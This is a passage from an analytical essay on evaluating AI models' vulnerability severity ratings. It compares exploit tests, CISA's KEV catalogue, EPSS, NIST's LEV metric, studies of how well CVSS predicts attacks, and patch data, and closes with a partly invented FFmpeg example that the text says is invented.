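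All of these tests can establish a minimum for what an attacker can do, but not a maximum. If a model rates a flaw's harm to confidentiality as None and a tester then uses the flaw to read private data, the rating is wrong. If a model rates a flaw Critical and the tester only manages to cause a crash, the rating might still be right.

Cost limits how often evaluators can use such tests. Mythos Preview's attempts in *ExploitBench* averaged about $204 each, or $612 for three attempts on one flaw. At that rate, three attempts on each of the 1,868 findings in Anthropic's November grid would cost over $1.1 million, not including the cost of building the test environments.

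### Lists of real attacks

A real attack is stronger evidence of danger than a laboratory test, because it shows that someone found the flaw worth using. CISA lists flaws that have been used in real attacks in its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. Mell and Spring (2025) explain in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a NIST white paper, that a listed flaw must also have a CVE identifier, matter to the computer systems of the US government or critical infrastructure, and have a patch or some other remedy.

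In December 2024, the catalogue contained 1,228 flaws, about 0.5% of all CVEs. Mell and Spring cite research finding that attackers had used about 5% of known vulnerabilities. If that is right, the catalogue includes only about a tenth of exploited flaws, partly because CISA limits its scope. An evaluator can use the catalogue to confirm that attackers have used a flaw, but not to rule it out.

Attacks can also come long after a flaw becomes public. Mell and Spring cite a finding that 66% of exploits target vulnerabilities at least five years old. An evaluator who checks a model's ratings against a year of attack data could therefore count many future targets as safe.

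### Forecasting attacks with EPSS

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST publishes, estimates the probability that security companies will observe an attack on a flaw in the next 30 days. It updates the estimates daily with a machine-learning model trained on attacks that a few companies have detected. The model's inputs include the flaw's age, the software's vendor, words in the flaw's description and any public attack code.

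Koscinski and colleagues point out that EPSS also uses CVSS metrics as inputs. Comparing a model's CVSS ratings with EPSS is therefore partly circular, because the EPSS forecast already includes some of the human judgments behind CVSS ratings.

Koscinski and colleagues tested EPSS forecasts by looking up the monthly scores that 1,226 flaws had before CISA added them to the KEV catalogue. Only 19.9% had reached 0.5. Another 22.4% had no score before the listing, and if those are excluded, the share rises to about 26%. The researchers conclude that EPSS may not be a reliable predictor of attacks.

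That conclusion is too harsh, because an accurate forecast of rare events will give most of them a low probability. Suppose 10,000 flaws each have a 1% chance of attack in the next month. Attackers will use about 100 of them, and a perfect forecaster would have scored each one 0.01. A fairer test would check whether attackers use about 1% of the flaws scored 0.01 and about half of those scored 0.5. A study of attacked flaws alone cannot show this. The results do show that a low EPSS score doesn't mean a flaw is safe.

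### NIST's estimate of past attacks

Mell and Spring use old EPSS scores to estimate the probability that someone has already observed an attack on a flaw. They divide the time since its first EPSS score into 30-day periods and take the score at the start of each one. If those scores are p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then:

LEV ≥ 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

LEV stands for "likely exploited vulnerabilities". Each bracket is the probability of no observed attack in one period, so their product is the probability of none in any period. The formula gives a minimum because EPSS, by design, doesn't account for past attacks on a flaw, and past attacks would make future ones more likely. If the last period is shorter than 30 days, the formula reduces that period's score in proportion.

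Small monthly chances of exploitation can add up to a large one. CVE-2023-1730, a flaw in a WordPress plugin, never had an EPSS score above 0.16 in the 20 periods that NIST examined, but its LEV probability was 0.70.

NIST does not know how accurate these estimates are, because testing them properly would require attack data that companies do not publish. Even a list of every flaw with an LEV probability above 0.1 would include at most 60% of the KEV catalogue. Since LEV is calculated entirely from EPSS scores, agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Introduces New Metric to Measure Likelihood of Vulnerability Exploits* reports that a fourth version of EPSS came out in March 2025, while NIST's published results use earlier versions.

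### How well does CVSS predict attacks?

CVSS scores are only weakly related to real attacks. *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?* (Allodi and Massacci, 2013) compared the scores of 49,599 flaws in the NVD with those of 1,277 flaws that the security company Symantec had seen in real attacks. Of the attacked flaws, 52% scored below 9 and 21% below 6.

| CVSS version 2 score | Flaws in the NVD | Flaws in Symantec's attack records | Share attacked |
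|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or higher | 7,026 | 612 | 8.7% |
| 6 to 8.9 | 20,858 | 393 | 1.9% |
| Below 6 | 21,715 | 272 | 1.3% |

A company that repaired every flaw scored 6 or higher would have repaired 79% of the flaws that attackers had used. But it would have had to repair 56% of all the flaws in the database, and attackers had used fewer than 4% of the flaws it repaired.

The table shows that attackers used high-scoring flaws more often, but the score may not be the reason. High-scoring flaws might, for example, be more common in popular software. Allodi and Massacci (2014) therefore borrowed a method from medicine in *Comparing vulnerability severity and exploits using case-control studies*. Researchers who study smoking and cancer compare patients with similar people who do not have the disease. Allodi and Massacci likewise compared attacked flaws with samples of flaws that had similar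 characteristics.

In the 2013 version of the study, choosing what to repair by CVSS score alone reduced the risk of attack by only about 3%. Considering whether attack code was public or for sale on the black market could raise the reduction to as much as 60%. But Allodi and Massacci selected the vulnerabilities for comparison partly by their values on individual CVSS metrics, which may have made the score seem less related to attacks than it is.

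The eight metric values in a CVSS vector may be more useful than the score calculated from them. *Attack Potential in Impact and Complexity* (2018) proposes a different measure based on the same vector and reports that patching by it reduced risk at least as much as current best practice, with about half as many flaws to patch. A model could therefore choose the right values and still produce scores that predict attacks poorly, because the standard formula was not designed to weight the metrics for that purpose.

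### CVSS was never meant to predict attacks

Defenders of CVSS can reply that it measures severity, not risk, so these studies test it on a task it was not designed for. Allodi and Massacci agree, but object that people use it to measure risk anyway. Under US government rules, for instance, organisations were to use base scores to help decide which flaws to repair first.

The reply is right, and it also applies to tests of AI systems. If a model rates a flaw Critical and nobody attacks it, that doesn't make the rating wrong. Koscinski and colleagues overlook this when they argue that CVSS should have scored all 13 attacked flaws in their study above 9 because attackers were using them. An attack shows that a flaw can be exploited, but it doesn't make a minor flaw more damaging.

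Attackers also choose targets for reasons that have little to do with severity. They can reach more victims through a flaw in a popular browser than through the same flaw in a program with 500 users. If they already have a reliable way into a product, they may ignore a second flaw that is equally dangerous. A high rating can also lead users to install the patch quickly, which prevents the attacks that would have confirmed the rating.

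Records of attacks have gaps as well. Symantec's data covered attacks that its own products detected, and left out individual hackers who targeted particular companies. The records also come from a time when writing an attack took scarce expertise. Cheng and colleagues expect models to make that expertise much less necessary. If they are right, attackers may start using flaws that were previously too much trouble to exploit, and old attack data will become a worse guide to which flaws are safe to leave unfixed.

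### When scoring systems disagree

An evaluator could check one scoring system against another if they all measured the same thing. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) describes a study of about 132,000 CVSS scores and 270,000 EPSS records that found no clear correlation between the two. Koscinski and colleagues compared CVSS, EPSS and SSVC with the Exploitability Index, which uses machine learning to estimate the likelihood of attacks based on a flaw's description and its product's history.

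Kappa between different systems ranged from −0.01 to 0.03, which is no better than chance. Only five flaws ranked in the top 100 of all four systems.

These figures make the disagreement look slightly worse than it is. To calculate kappa, the researchers divided each scale into equal bands and counted a match when two systems put a flaw in the same band. But a CVSS score of 7 out of 10 and an EPSS probability of 0.7 mean different things, so there is no reason to expect them to match. Comparing ranks avoids this problem, and CVSS had a weak to moderate rank correlation with both EPSS and the Exploitability Index. Ties also make the lists of top flaws less meaningful, since 178 other flaws in the CVSS ranking had the same score as the one in twentieth place.

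CVSS scored 12 of the 13 attacked flaws at 7 or higher, but it also scored more than half of all 600 flaws that high. EPSS scored nine of the 13 below 0.1 and one above, and had not yet scored the other three. A team that followed CVSS would have caught nearly all of the attacked flaws by treating most flaws as urgent, while a team that waited for a high EPSS score would have had little work but missed almost all of the attacked flaws.

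Koscinski and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the systems' different purposes. CVSS estimates how dangerous a flaw is, EPSS estimates how likely it is to be attacked in the near future, and SSVC recommends what an organisation should do. Averaging their outputs would not reveal the true severity. The researchers say the field lacks comprehensive data on severity itself and call for records of how much damage attacks did to the organisations they hit. Such records would be a better test of severity ratings than a list of attacked flaws, though they would still cover only the flaws that attackers chose to exploit.

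### Patches and advisories

Severity ratings can be checked against patches, because a maintainer's decision to spend time repairing a flaw is some evidence of its severity. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable sign of impact than the number of findings that security firms have confirmed, but calls it a lagging indicator because patches take a long time to create. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings by November 2, 2026. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of them and patched 629, or about 12% of those reported.

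The other 88% are not necessarily minor, since many reports were recent and some maintainers were short of time. A volunteer may take months to repair a serious flaw that requires a redesign, but only a few minutes to repair a trivial one. The curl project, for example, fixed its harmless retry-delay bug within two days. An evaluator who used patch speed to measure severity would mostly be measuring how easy the repair was and how busy the maintainer was.

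A maintainer's decision not to patch a real bug is also hard to interpret. If the maintainer left it unpatched because users can rarely reach the affected code, the decision may be good evidence of low severity in the installations the maintainer has in mind. Someone who uses the software differently could still be at risk.

Security advisories have similar problems, because publishing one is optional. An advisory shows that a maintainer thought users should know about a flaw. If there is no advisory, the flaw may have been minor, the project may not usually publish them, or nobody may have had time to write one.

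Users' behaviour is also hard to interpret. Mell and Spring cite research showing that companies repair about 16% of their vulnerabilities each month, and they attribute the low rate to the expense of testing patches before installing them. A slow repair may reflect the cost of downtime more than the severity of the flaw.

### One flaw, several different results

Different checks on severity can give very different results for the same flaw. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found a flaw in FFmpeg, a library many video services use to process files, after fuzzers (programs that test software with huge numbers of random inputs) and human reviewers had missed it for 16 years. A specially made video file causes FFmpeg to write a few bytes outside the memory it should use, which crashes the program. Carlini and colleagues did not consider the flaw Critical because they thought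 it would be hard to turn into a working attack.

During those 16 years, the flaw had no CVE, so it could not have a KEV catalogue entry or an EPSS score. The lack of either was evidence only that nobody had reported the flaw.

The table continues the story with invented results, apart from the detector's report and the CVSS arithmetic.

| Check | Result | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-error detector | Reports the faulty write | The bug is real |
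| Two-hour exploit test | Produces only a crash | This attacker could do no more in the time allowed |
| CVSS 3.1 score for a website that processes uploaded videos automatically | 7.5, High | Anyone on the internet can crash the service |
| CVSS 3.1 score for a desktop program | 5.5, Medium | A user has to open the file first |
| KEV catalogue | Not listed | CISA has not listed an attack |
| EPSS | 0.02 | An attack in the next 30 days is unlikely |
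| LEV after twelve 30-day periods at 0.02 | 0.22 | Someone may already have observed an attack |
| Maintainer | Patches it in a week without an advisory | The repair was worth making |

All of these results could be accurate. The two CVSS scores differ because the website processes files without anyone opening them. A company that uses FFmpeg in only one of these ways needs only the score for that use. EPSS and LEV differ because EPSS covers the next month and LEV covers the past year. The quick patch is consistent with either CVSS score.

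If a more skilled tester then used the flaw to take full control of FFmpeg, the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability would all be High. The website's score would rise to 9.8, Critical, and the desktop program's to 7.8, High. Both earlier scores would have been too low because they were based on a crash being the worst outcome. The first exploit test would still accurately record what one attacker achieved in two hours, but an evaluator who had used it as the answer key would have marked a model wrong for answering 9.8.
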